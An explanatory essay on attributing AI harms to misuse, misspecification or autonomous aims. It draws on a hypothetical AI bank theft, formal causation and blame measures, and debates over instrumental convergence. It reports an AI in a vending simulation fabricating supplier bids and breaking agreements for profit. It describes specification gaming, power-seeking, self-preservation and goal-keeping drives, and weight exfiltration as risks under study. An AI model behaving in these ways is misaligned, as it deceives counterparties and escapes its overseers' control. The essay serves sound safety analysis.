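# Harm from human instructions and harm from autonomous superintelligence: causes and responsibility

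## What misuse, misspecification and autonomous harm mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) can cause harm because a person orders it, because a person asks for something harmless but leaves out something that matters, or because the system acts on an aim that nobody gave it. AI safety researchers usually call the first *misuse* and often group the other two as *misalignment*. The cause of a harm affects who is to blame, who should compensate the victims and what would have prevented it, but the cause may not be clear from the damage alone.

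The developer builds and trains the AI model. The deployer puts it into service, often inside a product, and the user gives it a task. One company can be both developer and deployer.

### One theft with three causes

The following example of a bank theft is slightly adapted from *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), which uses it in experiments on how people assign cause and blame. In every version, a powerful general-purpose AI breaks into hundreds of accounts at the fictional Zonda National Bank, and the bank and its clients lose millions of dollars. The user, Henry Brown, wants money for a political campaign. The versions differ only in what happens before the break-in.

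- **The ordered theft.** Brown tells the AI to make money quickly by breaking into accounts at the bank. The AI finds flaws in the bank's security, gets past the protections and transfers the money out.
- **The make-money theft.** Brown asks the AI to make money quickly and leaves it there. He mentions no bank and no crime. The AI compares several options and settles on hacking as the best way to do what he asked.
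- **The power-seeking theft.** Brown gives no order. He tells the AI about his political projects and his hope of funding a campaign, and the conversation sets off something in the system: it infers that money would increase its own influence, which it has come to treat as valuable. It hacks the bank and sends the money to accounts that it created and controls.

| | Who set the goal | Who chose the means | Kind of harm |
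|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered theft | Brown | Brown | Misuse |
| Make-money theft | Brown | The AI | Misspecification |
| Power-seeking theft | The AI | The AI | Autonomous harm |

The column on means slightly simplifies the facts. Even in the theft that Brown ordered, he chose the means only in the sense that he chose the crime. He did not say which security flaw to exploit or where to send the money, and the AI worked that out.

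*Misuse* is harm that a person intends and uses an AI to cause. *Risk Decomposition*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, attributes the harm to the humans' goals, treats the AI as just a tool, and counts states and corporations among the possible misusers. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) defines misuse more narrowly, requiring that the user act against the developer's intent. Under that definition, a developer who ordered an AI to commit a theft would not be misusing it. The definition suits a company planning defences against outsiders, but it is too narrow for assigning responsibility.

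*Misspecification* is harm resulting from a goal, reward or instruction that did not match what its author meant. Brown presumably meant "make money legally" but left out "legally", which a human assistant would have taken for granted.

A milder case than the make-money theft has already occurred in simulation. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test of the same name by the company Andon Labs, in which an AI runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year, negotiating with suppliers and setting prices. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that in one round of this kind of test, each model was simply told to maximise its bank balance at the end of the year. In a later run, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 reached a record average balance of $11,182. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* recounts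 that it did so by making up supplier bids, breaking agreements with rival agents and ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds. Nobody had asked the model to invent bids, which were a means of increasing its balance. No real customer lost anything, and behaviour in a simulation may not carry over to a live business.

Misspecification also differs from a mistake, which Shah and colleagues treat as a separate area of risk. In a mistake, the system does not know that its output will do harm. For example, an AI might empty the wrong account because the bank's records were out of date. The AI in the make-money theft had the relevant facts when it robbed the bank, so the theft was not a mistake.

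*Autonomous harm* is harm from an aim or choice of the system's own that no person gave it or wanted. Many writers call this misalignment, but that word usually covers more. For Shah and colleagues, a system is misaligned when it causes harm for reasons that lie in the system or its training and that its designers would not endorse. The make-money theft and the power-seeking theft both meet that test. The narrower term is useful because it keeps them apart, though there is some overlap at the edge, since the AI in the make-money theft also made a choice that nobody wanted. What separates them is the purpose of the hacking. In the make-money theft it served a goal that Brown had set, and in the power-seeking theft it served a goal that no person had set. (Critics dispute whether lines like this hold up in real cases.)

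Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that misaligned AI and the misuse of well-aligned AI both carry a risk of catastrophe, and that reducing one risk can increase the other. An AI that faithfully serves its user's goals is less likely to steal to gain power for itself, but more useful to a user like Brown who wants it to steal for him. They think many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, but that techniques that don't are possible in principle.

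### Wiener's warning

The worry about specification goes back to Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *TASRA* (2023), a survey of large-scale risks from AI, Critch and Russell count him among the first scientists to warn of danger from advanced machines, and credit him with tracing it to the difficulty of giving a machine the right purpose. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) considered machines that, once started, act too fast for people to intervene. He warned that anyone who uses such a machine must first make certain that "the purpose put into the machine" matches what people actually want.

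Wiener's examples resemble the make-money theft. In one, someone programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity, and the owner goes bankrupt making unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. In another, W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as a payment from the factory whose machinery has just killed his son. Wiener also imagined a machine that learns to fight a war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from the country's goals, the machine may sacrifice the country's survival to win on points.

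The warning applies only if the machine's purpose is wrong and people cannot correct the machine in time. A badly specified machine usually does little harm if it runs slowly and in plain view, with someone ready to switch it off.

### Written programs and trained models

The war-game example depends on a machine that learns, unlike an ordinary program, which programmers write line by line. A bank's software for standing orders, for example, checks the date and the balance and then moves the stated sum, because somebody wrote those steps. If it moves the wrong sum, an engineer can look for the faulty line.

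Developers of a trained model write a procedure for adjusting it. The model contains a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which turn an input into an output. The developers show the model data, or let it attempt tasks, and score the results. A score for an attempt at a task is called a reward. After each round, the procedure shifts the weights slightly so that outputs which scored well become more likely. Eventually the model may be able to write an essay or find a hole in a bank's security, although nobody has written instructions for doing either. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) calls such systems under-specified because they can reach goals without an explicit set of instructions, which makes their outputs less certain than those of traditional software.

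Wiener had seen a small version of this in machines that played checkers. The simplest kind scored each possible move by adding up factors such as pieces gained and freedom of movement, each with a fixed weight, and chose the move with the highest total. A learning machine periodically reviewed the record of earlier games and calculated which weights correlated best with winning. After 10 to 20 hours of this, Wiener reported, it could beat the person who had programmed it. He took that as evidence against the popular belief that a machine can produce only what someone put into it.

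Arthur Samuel, who wrote IBM's checkers program, defended the popular belief in *Science* four months later. As quoted on Today in Science History's page *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine "does not possess a will", and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own or follow from rules the programmer specified.

The two men largely agreed about how the machine worked. The programmer wrote the rule for changing the weights, and the games determined their values. Samuel's view still holds as a claim about origins, since every weight in a modern model results from data, rewards and procedures that people chose. It is much weaker as a claim about control, because Samuel also wrote that a machine can do nothing until someone has instructed it how to proceed, and a trained model works without that instruction.

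Training is therefore a second source of misspecification. Shah and colleagues describe an AI that learns to trade shares. It earns reward for making money and loses reward when its trainers catch it insider trading. Together, these rules reward undetected fraud, which nobody meant to teach. They call this *specification gaming*, in which the reward or the data gives the system an incentive that its designers did not want. A subtler failure is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a model learns an unintended goal that happened to fit everything in training. For example, a model that writes software may learn to get its changes accepted instead of learning to write good code. Nobody can see the difference as long as reviewers accept only good code, but it appears when the model finds another way to get changes accepted.

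The theft that followed Brown's request to make money probably required failures in both the request and the model's training. The request was vague, but vague requests are common and don't normally lead to robbery. The training must also have left the model ready to treat robbery as an option.

Training and autonomy are different, though. A *specified system* follows steps that people set, toward a goal they chose. An *autonomous system* chooses its own means and, in the strongest case, its own goals. A spam filter is a trained model with almost no autonomy, because it can only label messages. The AI in the ordered theft is also a trained model, and it behaves much like a specified system because Brown decided everything except the technical details.

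### Superintelligence as the limiting case

A *superintelligence* is an AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive work. Shah and colleagues' safety plan covers systems that match or exceed the top one per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They leave the new risks of superintelligence to later research.

A highly capable system is not necessarily autonomous. If a superintelligence did exactly what Brown told it to, the ordered theft would still be misuse, only on a larger scale. The power-seeking theft requires a system that has acquired an aim of its own and can hack a bank, but that system need not be a superintelligence. Shah and colleagues explain how such an aim could arise. Gaining resources and influence helps with a great many tasks, so training is likely to reinforce both. A model that could plan far ahead might then pursue them in situations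 its developers never considered. Writing in 2025, they were least sure whether habits rewarded in training would develop into long-term goals, and rated this anywhere from very unlikely to plausible.

A superintelligence with its own aims is the extreme case of the power-seeking theft. It would not need Brown's remark about his campaign to prompt it, and it might find means that no human had thought of. People would also have less chance of stopping it, since supervision gets harder as the gap in ability widens. Wiener's second condition, that nobody can step in before the damage is done, would then hold almost by definition. People would have contributed to the theft only by building the system, training it and switching it on.

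### Four questions in the word "responsible"

Whether that remaining part makes anyone responsible depends on what "responsible" means. The word can cover four separate questions: who caused the theft, who is to blame for it, who must pay, and who must prevent it. Porter and colleagues take a similar four-part division from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart and attach conditions to each part.

Their fairly generous test counts something as a cause if it is a necessary element in a set of conditions that are together sufficient for the outcome. The causes of the power-seeking theft include Brown's remark, the AI's actions, the developer's training and the holes in the bank's security, and the test does not rank them. It applies to things and events as well as people, so we can call an AI a cause without deciding whether it has a mind.

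Blame, or *moral responsibility*, requires much more. The person must have been a cause, been able to choose otherwise, been able to reasonably foresee the result, and fallen short of a duty or of ordinary care for others. Brown meets every condition in the ordered theft. In the power-seeking theft he is only a cause, because no reasonable person expects a chat about politics to lead to a bank robbery. Porter and colleagues rule out blaming the AI in any version because they hold that it cannot choose to act otherwise, a position some philosophers reject.

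*Liability* is a legal obligation to pay compensation or face a penalty after a harm. Criminal punishment generally requires a forbidden act committed with a guilty state of mind, such as intention or recklessness. Compensation can be owed in a wider range of cases. A victim who sues for negligence must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the loss, and that the duty covers that kind of loss. Other rules can require payment from someone who was not at fault. An employer may have to pay for an employee's wrong, and *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on AI in safety-critical systems, notes that this can happen even when the employer did nothing to cause it. If Brown had carried out the ordered theft as part of his job, his employer might owe the bank money without having done anything wrong.

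A *preventive duty* exists before any harm does. The Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI, which *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) summarises in a discussion of military AI, phrases the question as "Whose duty was it (or is it) to do something about this?" Such duties can come from laws such as the European Union's AI Act, which requires producers of high-risk systems to assess them before release. Porter and colleagues add that a duty should be clear, suited to its context, achievable for whoever holds it and compatible with their other duties. It would be hard to give Brown a duty to test whether the model hacks banks, because he has neither the skill nor the access.

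These questions can have different answers for the same theft. Suppose that in the make-money version a manager at the developer had cancelled the security tests to save time, and the deployer had given the AI unrestricted internet access. The AI would be the nearest cause, and the manager would most likely be to blame. The developer might have to pay because it employed the manager, and the deployer would have had the duty to limit what the AI could reach.

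## How the same outcome can have different causes

An investigator who saw only the empty accounts at Zonda National Bank could not tell whether Brown had ordered the robbery or the AI had taken the money for its own purposes. To find the cause, the investigator would have to ask what would have happened if the circumstances had been different. The simplest version of that question gives the wrong answer when two causes are present at once.

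### The but-for test

Lawyers usually start with the *but-for test*, under which A is a cause of B if B would not have happened without A. The test works for the thefts described so far. The ordered theft would not have happened without Brown's order, nor the power-seeking theft without the AI's aim of gaining influence.

A human order and the AI's own aim can both be present in the same case. Brown orders the AI to rob the bank, but the AI already wants money for its own ends and would have robbed the bank that evening anyway. If either the order or the aim were absent, the other would still lead the AI to rob the bank, so by the but-for test neither caused the theft.

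Philosophers call such an outcome *overdetermined*. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, give the example of an election that a candidate wins 11 to 0. No single voter could have changed the result by voting differently, so under the but-for test none of the eleven caused the victory.

A related problem arises when one cause produces an outcome before another can. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, uses a well-known example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if Suzy hadn't thrown hers, but we still want to say that Suzy broke it and Billy did not.

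### Actual causes

In 2001 Halpern and Judea Pearl, both computer scientists, proposed a definition of *actual cause* that handles both problems. It starts from a model of the situation. The modeller picks the variables that matter, such as whether Suzy throws, and writes an equation for each, specifying how its value depends on the others. To find out what would have happened without Suzy's throw, the modeller sets that variable to "no", overriding its equation, and works out the rest.

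An event is then an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. The outcome depends on the event, either as things stood or under some permitted change to the other variables.
3. The event contains nothing superfluous. Without this condition, "dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing" would count as a cause of a fire.

Deciding which changes the second condition should permit is hard. If it lets us suppose that Billy doesn't throw, the bottle's breaking depends on Suzy's throw, which is the right result. But if it lets us suppose that Suzy doesn't throw, the breaking depends on Billy's throw too. Halpern and Pearl dealt with this by adding variables for whose rock hits the bottle. Their definition requires a cause to still produce the outcome when the modeller resets the steps in between to what they actually were. Billy's rock never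 hit the intact bottle, so with that step reset, his throw doesn't break it and doesn't count as a cause.

Halpern's 2015 version is simpler and stricter. The modeller may hold other variables fixed only at their actual values. If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit, and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle survives. Her throw is therefore a cause, and no choice of variables to hold fixed makes Billy's throw one.

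The 2001 and 2015 definitions disagree about the theft in which the AI had both an order and its own aim. Under the 2001 definition, the order and the aim are each a cause, because the theft depends on either one once we imagine the other absent. The 2015 definition doesn't allow this, so the order and the aim together are a single cause and each is only part of it. Halpern gets the same result for a forest fire started by lightning and an arsonist's match, when either would have been enough. He thinks this is arguably an advantage of the 2015 definition, since the verdict is the same under the older one whether the fire needed both sources or only one.

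More detail about the mechanism can show which was the actual cause. Suppose the bank's records show that the AI moved the money to its own accounts an hour before Brown's order arrived. Then the AI's aim, like Suzy's rock, is an actual cause, and the order is not, even though it would have been enough by itself.

Two investigators who share a definition can therefore still disagree, because only one of them has included the timing. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, accepts that every verdict is relative to a model and that there may be no single right model. He counts this in the definition's favour, because the dispute becomes one about which model better describes the world, which is what people argue about in court anyway. But whoever builds the model strongly influences the answer. Halpern notes that a model with no variable for smoking can never show that smoking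 caused someone's lung cancer. Similarly, a developer that investigates the Zonda theft using a model with no variable for safeguards will never find that it was one of the causes.

### Scoring the causes of the theft

An actual cause is all or nothing. Chockler and Halpern extended the 2001 definition to a score between 0 and 1, which they call the *degree of responsibility*. Anything that isn't a cause scores 0. A cause scores

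1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that cause. In the 11–0 election, five other voters must switch sides before any one vote becomes decisive, so each voter scores 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, every winning vote is already decisive and scores 1.

To apply this to the theft, let U stand for the user's order, A for an aim of the AI's own that leads it to steal, and D for a missing safeguard, one that the developer left out and that would have blocked the break-in. Then:

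theft = (U or A) and D

Suppose all three are present. Putting the safeguard back would stop the theft with no other change, so for D, k is 0 and the score is 1. Withdrawing the order would stop the theft only if the AI's own aim were removed first, so for U, k is 1 and the score is 1/2. The same reasoning gives A a score of 1/2, which leaves D as the only but-for cause.

| What was present | Order (U) | AI's own aim (A) | Missing safeguard (D) |
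|---|---|---|---|
| Order, aim and missing safeguard | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Order and missing safeguard | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Aim and missing safeguard | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The second row is the ordered theft and the third is the power-seeking theft. All three rows end in the same loss. If this model is right, an investigator who knows only that the theft happened can infer that the safeguard was missing and that there was an order, an aim or both, but cannot tell which of these it was. The safeguard would have prevented the theft in every row, but Brown withholding the order would have prevented it only in the second.

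To describe the make-money theft, the equation needs two new variables in place of U and A, one for Brown's vague request and one for the model's readiness to rob. The theft required both of these and the missing safeguard, so each of the three is a but-for cause with a score of 1, and the theft is not overdetermined.

The scores add up to 2 in every row of the table and to 6 in the 6–5 election, so they are not shares of the blame, and a court could not use them directly to divide a bill. Each score also falls as the number of sufficient causes grows. Brown's score drops from 1 to 1/2 if the AI has an aim of its own, even though he has done nothing differently. If five users had separately ordered the same theft from an AI with no such aim, each would score 1/5.

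Even so, the score matches some human judgements fairly well. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of how people explain events, describes an experiment by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which groups played a game of counting triangles. The score predicted how much responsibility participants assigned to each player better than a simple counterfactual model did, and better than a measure based on how far off each player's count was.

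### Intent, knowledge and norms

Chockler and Halpern deliberately left intentions and alternative actions out of the score. They have no doubt that Harry Truman was partly responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but they say that a moral verdict on the bombing also requires looking at what else he could have done. Because the score ignores intentions, a user who pasted in the order to rob the bank without reading it would get the same score as Brown, who meant it.

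They account for what a person knew with a second measure, the *degree of blame*. This is the person's average degree of responsibility across the situations the person thought possible before acting, weighted by how likely each one seemed. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner. Only one rifle has live bullets, the rest have blanks, and none of the marksmen knows who has the live ones. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

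Suppose the manager who left out the safeguard thought there was a 1 in 20 chance that a user would order a theft or that the AI would develop an aim leading to one. The missing safeguard's degree of responsibility is 1 in those cases, and in the rest there is no theft. The manager's degree of blame is therefore 1/20, although the missing safeguard's degree of responsibility for the actual theft is 1. If the manager should have known the risk was higher, the measure can instead use the beliefs the manager ought to have had. Chockler and Halpern give the example of a doctor who prescribes a drug without checking for high blood pressure, when the medical literature documents the danger well.

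Norms are harder to add. In another of Halpern's examples, an assassin decides at the last minute not to poison someone's coffee. A bodyguard who doesn't know this adds an antidote, and the victim survives. Either the assassin's change of heart or the antidote would have been enough, so the equation has the same form as "U or A". But most people deny that the antidote caused the victim to survive, while they would probably accept that Brown's order helped to cause the theft. In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, Halpern (2008) concluded that causality must involve more than the equations, and added a theory of what normally happens. In later versions, a modeller disregards imagined situations that are less normal than the real one.

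The theft would have failed if the developer had installed the safeguard, so that omission is a but-for cause. It would also have failed if a passer-by had cut the AI's internet cable, so the passer-by's inaction is a but-for cause too. We single out the developer because developers are supposed to install safeguards, and nobody expects strangers to cut cables. That expectation has to come from something other than the but-for test.

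### A test for agency

Using the variable A assumes that an AI can have an aim. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a way to check this by defining an agent as, roughly, a system that would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent in this sense, because it would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock may be the right size to block a pipe, but it isn't an agent, since it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

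Their simplest worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Going right therefore gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and going left gets it 30% of the time. If experimenters start putting the cheese mostly on the left, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it will start going left. Without that chance, such as if they moved the cheese once in secret, even a very clever mouse would go the wrong way.

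The same kind of test for the theft is to block the route. A fixed program that exploits one flaw in the bank's login page stops working when the bank repairs the flaw. An agent would look for another way in, for example by tricking an employee into giving up a password. A single repair might not be enough to tell them apart, because a programmer could have written in a second route as a fallback. The program and the agent behave differently when they meet an obstacle that the programmer never foresaw.

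Many trained systems fail this test on their own. Reinforcement learning, or training by reward, usually produces a model that stays fixed afterwards. If its actions began to have different effects, it would carry on as before until someone retrained it. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that the training process is an agent but the finished model generally isn't. They treat a thermostat similarly. It would not adapt if the heater began to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would do that. Much of the apparent purpose of simple systems like these comes from the people and procedures that made them.

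The AI in the Zonda thefts is more plausibly an agent in its own right. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) describes language agents, in which a person supplies an objective, a language model makes a plan, and the system carries out the plan and updates it using feedback. Such a system can respond to a failed break-in without retraining.

The test can also distinguish an effect that a system aims at from a side effect. Kenton and colleagues consider a content recommendation system that may push its users towards more extreme opinions, which make their clicks easier to predict. They show that one proposed remedy, rewarding the system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts instead of for actual clicks, may fail if the model was built from data on how past users reacted. The system would then recommend different content if people's opinions responded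 differently to recommendations, so its influence on opinions is goal-directed. With a user model built in another way, the influence could be a side effect, even though users' opinions might shift just as far.

Passing the test shows that a system is pursuing a goal, but not who gave it that goal. The AI that robs the bank on Brown's orders and the power-seeking AI would both look for another way in. To tell their goals apart, an investigator could change what the theft achieves. If stolen money could no longer reach Brown, the AI in the make-money theft would have to find another way to make money for him, but the power-seeking AI would have no reason to stop.

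### Paperclips and instrumental convergence

Very capable AIs might act similarly whatever their goals were, which would make the goals harder to tell apart. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the standard example, a superintelligence that makes paperclips, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). A well-meaning team designs the system but makes a serious mistake in setting its goals, so that its top goal is to make paperclips. It turns first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories because it needs the material, not because it is hostile to people.

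Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, set out the reasoning as two theses. The *orthogonality thesis* holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that the system pursues for its own sake. A superintelligence could care only about calculating the digits of pi. The *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that some intermediate goals are useful for such a wide range of final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's list has five:

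- **Survival.** An agent that still exists in the future can go on working towards its goal.
- **Keeping its goals.** An agent whose goals change will probably stop working towards the old ones.
- **Greater intelligence.** Better reasoning leads to better decisions.
- **Better technology.** It turns the same inputs into more of what the agent wants.
- **Resources.** Matter, energy and computing power can serve almost any project.

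Stephen Omohundro, an AI researcher, had made a similar argument in 2008. He called these tendencies "basic drives" and expected advanced AI systems to have them unless someone explicitly counteracted them. Bostrom thought the word "drive" was misleading because it suggests an inner urge. He pointed out that most people have good reasons to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

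A factory owner might tell one superintelligence to make as many paperclips as possible, which is a misspecified goal. Another might acquire an interest in the digits of pi that nobody gave it or wanted. Both could use more computers, energy and raw material, and both would do worse if someone switched them off. If each could take what it needed without much risk, people might lose everything in either case, and the evidence left behind might be mostly power stations and data centres.

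A modest goal can also be unsafe. Bostrom describes an AI whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could keep using resources to check and recheck that there are 32 and that they meet the specifications. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but if checking has no downside for the AI and it has no other use for the resources, it never has a reason to stop.

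Bostrom acknowledged that gathering resources may not be worth the effort for an agent that has no easy way to do it or that has equally powerful rivals. His most alarming conclusions concern a superintelligence with no serious opposition.

### Would most goals really favour power?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to test the convergence thesis. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires we know nothing about. He represents how much she wants each possible outcome as a number, and treats those numbers as random, with no outcome favoured in advance. Sia always chooses the act with the highest expected value. Gallow asks whether we can predict her choices any better than by guessing.

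For a single choice between two acts, we can't. Sia is as likely to prefer one as the other, whether the choice is between two prizes or between robbing a bank and leaving it alone. Gallow did find three biases when there are more options or a series of choices:

- **Less left to chance.** Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts whose results are predictable.
- **Keeping her desires.** Suppose she can either choose between two prizes with her present desires or adopt new desires that will make her take the first prize. There are three possible results, two of which involve keeping her desires. If all three are equally likely to be her favourite, she keeps her desires two times in three.
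- **More choices later.** Suppose she sees five prizes one at a time and can take only one. If each is equally likely to be her favourite, she passes over the first prize four times in five.

None of these is quite the same as wanting to survive or to gain resources. Gallow says a bias towards later choices could lead Sia to play Russian roulette, if surviving each round gave her another decision and the safe option ended the game. He also distinguishes what would be useful to have from what is worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help most people, but few try to become billionaires, because it would take too long and they might fail. An AI that only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to gather resources first. Gallow concludes that the thesis is "mostly false", with some grains of truth.

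Tarsney's paper, which is partly a reply, recovers more of the thesis. He measures power by what an agent could bring about. One position gives more power than another if it leaves open every mix of possible outcomes that the other does, and some more. The extra options can't hurt an agent who only wants the best available result, and for some goals they help. An agent with random goals is therefore more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. If the extra options help with any goal at all, the agent is practically certain to choose it.

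Survival usually counts as power in this sense, because an agent that survives can normally do nothing and get whatever would have happened after its destruction, or it can do something else. Free information also counts, because an agent can always ignore it.

But most real choices involve trade-offs, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what agents with unknown goals will do. The proof holds for three or more outcomes. Suppose there are ten. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the other, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/4, leaving each of the rest at 1/12. An agent that is happy with anything except one disaster prefers the first position, because it is certain to avoid the disaster there but has only an 11/12 chance of avoiding it in the second. An agent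 that wants only one particular outcome prefers the second position, which gives it a 1/4 chance instead of 1/9, so neither position is more powerful for both agents.

Much of the disagreement between Gallow and Tarsney comes from how they describe an outcome. Gallow counts how something comes about as part of the outcome, so Sia might dislike taking time away from her calculations to seize power, even if it would let her calculate more digits later. Tarsney's model leaves out preferences about the agent's own actions. He accepts that some agents might have them, but suggests that if we know nothing about an agent's goals, we have no more reason to expect it to dislike seeking power than to like it. Gallow is less sure whether agents are more likely to seek power overall. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, an online discussion of his draft, he wrote that more plans involve seeking power, which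 makes such plans likelier, but that they also leave more to chance, which makes them less likely. He did not know which effect would be larger.

Other parts of the thesis are in dispute too. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a paper in *Philosophical Studies*, argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals, although Gallow had found goal preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. An AI that wants power also may not want it enough to destroy anyone. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare it to a country that seeks power without wiping out its rivals, perhaps because it cares at least a little about the people who live in them.

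Random goals are also a poor description of systems that developers train for particular tasks. Gallow says that an AI trained for a task may be more likely to want to perform that task than to want something arbitrary. That could make power-seeking less likely if the task is harmless and the AI wants nothing else, or more likely if Shah and colleagues are right that training tends to directly reinforce gaining resources and influence. The mathematics cannot show which is the case, and Gallow calls for empirical work on what AI systems want.

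The objections weaken the claim that catastrophe is the default more than the claim that different goals could lead to the same catastrophe. The second claim requires only that taking control would help a system achieve some goals that people specified badly and some that nobody specified. Tarsney's results suggest that this is most likely when an AI could gain almost complete control. It would then find taking control attractive for nearly any goal, unless its prospects were already very good or it stood to lose a great deal by trying. In a world of many competing powers, seizing control is risky and means giving up other things, so an AI's choices would depend much more on its goals, and an investigator could learn something about those goals from its behaviour. The closer a system came to absolute power, the less its behaviour would reveal about whether a person had set its goal.

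## For and against sorting AI harms by whose intention caused them

Most classifications of AI risk sort harms by who intended them. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Ngo (2024) noted that speakers at an AI safety event disagreed about whether there were three types of risk or four, but all included misuse and misalignment. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do more or less any intellectual work.) He then proposed dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. Defenders of the distinction think it shows which safeguards would prevent a harm, while critics think it separates cases that need the same treatment and hides more important causes.

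### Google DeepMind's four areas

Google DeepMind's safety plan, by Shah and colleagues, divides harms from AI into four areas.

| Area | What happens | What drives the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user tells the AI to cause harm, against the developer's intent | The user is an adversary |
| Misalignment | The AI knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend | The AI is an adversary |
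| Mistakes | The AI causes harm without knowing that it will | The real world is complex |
| Structural risks | People, organisations or AIs interact harmfully, and no single one is at fault | Incentives and culture |

They chose these areas because each needs different safeguards. A developer can guard against malicious users by training the model to refuse harmful requests, restricting dangerous abilities to vetted users, watching for suspicious use and stopping outsiders from stealing the model's weights. None of this corrects a model whose own goals are wrong. The plan for misalignment is to supervise training better, partly by using AI to help people spot bad outputs. In case this fails, the developer also limits what the model can reach and keeps records of what it does, as a company might with an employee it doesn't trust.

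Mistakes involve no adversary, so testing and gradual release do much to prevent them. Shah and colleagues think severe harm is much less likely to come from mistakes than from misuse or misalignment. Structural risks usually require new norms or institutions, which one company cannot supply, so their plan leaves these risks out.

Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" in an unusually broad sense. They count an AI as knowing why it produced an output if the reason lies in the system or its training, even if the AI could not put that reason into words. A model that rejects loan applications because it has picked up a bias against a minority group is therefore misaligned, although few people would say it meant to discriminate. If an AI tells a joke about death without knowing that the listener is at a funeral, that is a mistake, because the joke did harm for a reason outside the system.

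The line between misalignment and mistakes depends less on what an AI intends than on where the fault is. In principle, engineers can find misalignment by examining the model alone, but they also need to know the circumstances to recognise misuse or a mistake. Someone who doubts that AIs have intentions could still accept this part of the scheme.

Shah and colleagues say their areas are not a strict categorisation, since they overlap and leave some harms out. For example, a misaligned AI might recruit a criminal to help copy its weights out of the company, combining misalignment and misuse. In such a case, they would start with the safeguards for both.

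### The MIT repository

A larger project sorts risks by cause without tying the causes to safeguards. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, a database based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had collected 1,612 risks from 65 earlier classifications by March 2025. They labelled each risk in three ways:

- **Entity.** A decision or action by a human or by an AI causes the risk.
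- **Intention.** The outcome is intentional if it was expected from pursuing a goal, and unintentional if it was unexpected.
- **Timing.** The risk occurs before or after the AI goes into service.

Under these definitions, an AI can act intentionally, as a person can. The risks divided almost evenly between human causes (39%) and AI causes (41%), and between intentional (34%) and unintentional (35%). The remaining 20% by entity and 31% by intention fell under "other".

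The scheme based on intention left many risks unsorted. This may be more because the sources described the risks vaguely than because they could not be sorted, since the coders recorded what each source had written without interpreting it.

### Harm that the builders did not want

A simpler use of the distinction is to say whether the people who switched on a lethal AI wanted it to kill everyone. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that people need some way to say this. He was commenting on *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (Krueger, 2023), which objected to dividing existential risks, such as human extinction, into accidents and misuse. Byrnes wrote that newcomers often assume those people must have wanted it, because a malicious person is a familiar danger and an AI that acts against its makers' wishes is "weird sci-fi stuff". Some still assume this after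 he has repeatedly told them otherwise.

Another commenter, Rob Bensinger, thought that the words "accident" and "misuse" might be poor choices but that the distinction was natural, because developers either intended the bad outcome or they didn't. If someone tries to become a dictator with the help of an AI but cannot control it, Bensinger counted that as an accident, because the person's goal doesn't matter if the AI won't carry it out.

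Bensinger's answer is more useful for preventing harm than for assigning blame. Suppose Brown ordered the theft from Zonda National Bank, but the AI kept the money for its own purposes. The developer would have to correct the AI's aims to prevent another such theft, as Bensinger's answer implies. But Brown would still be to blame for ordering the theft.

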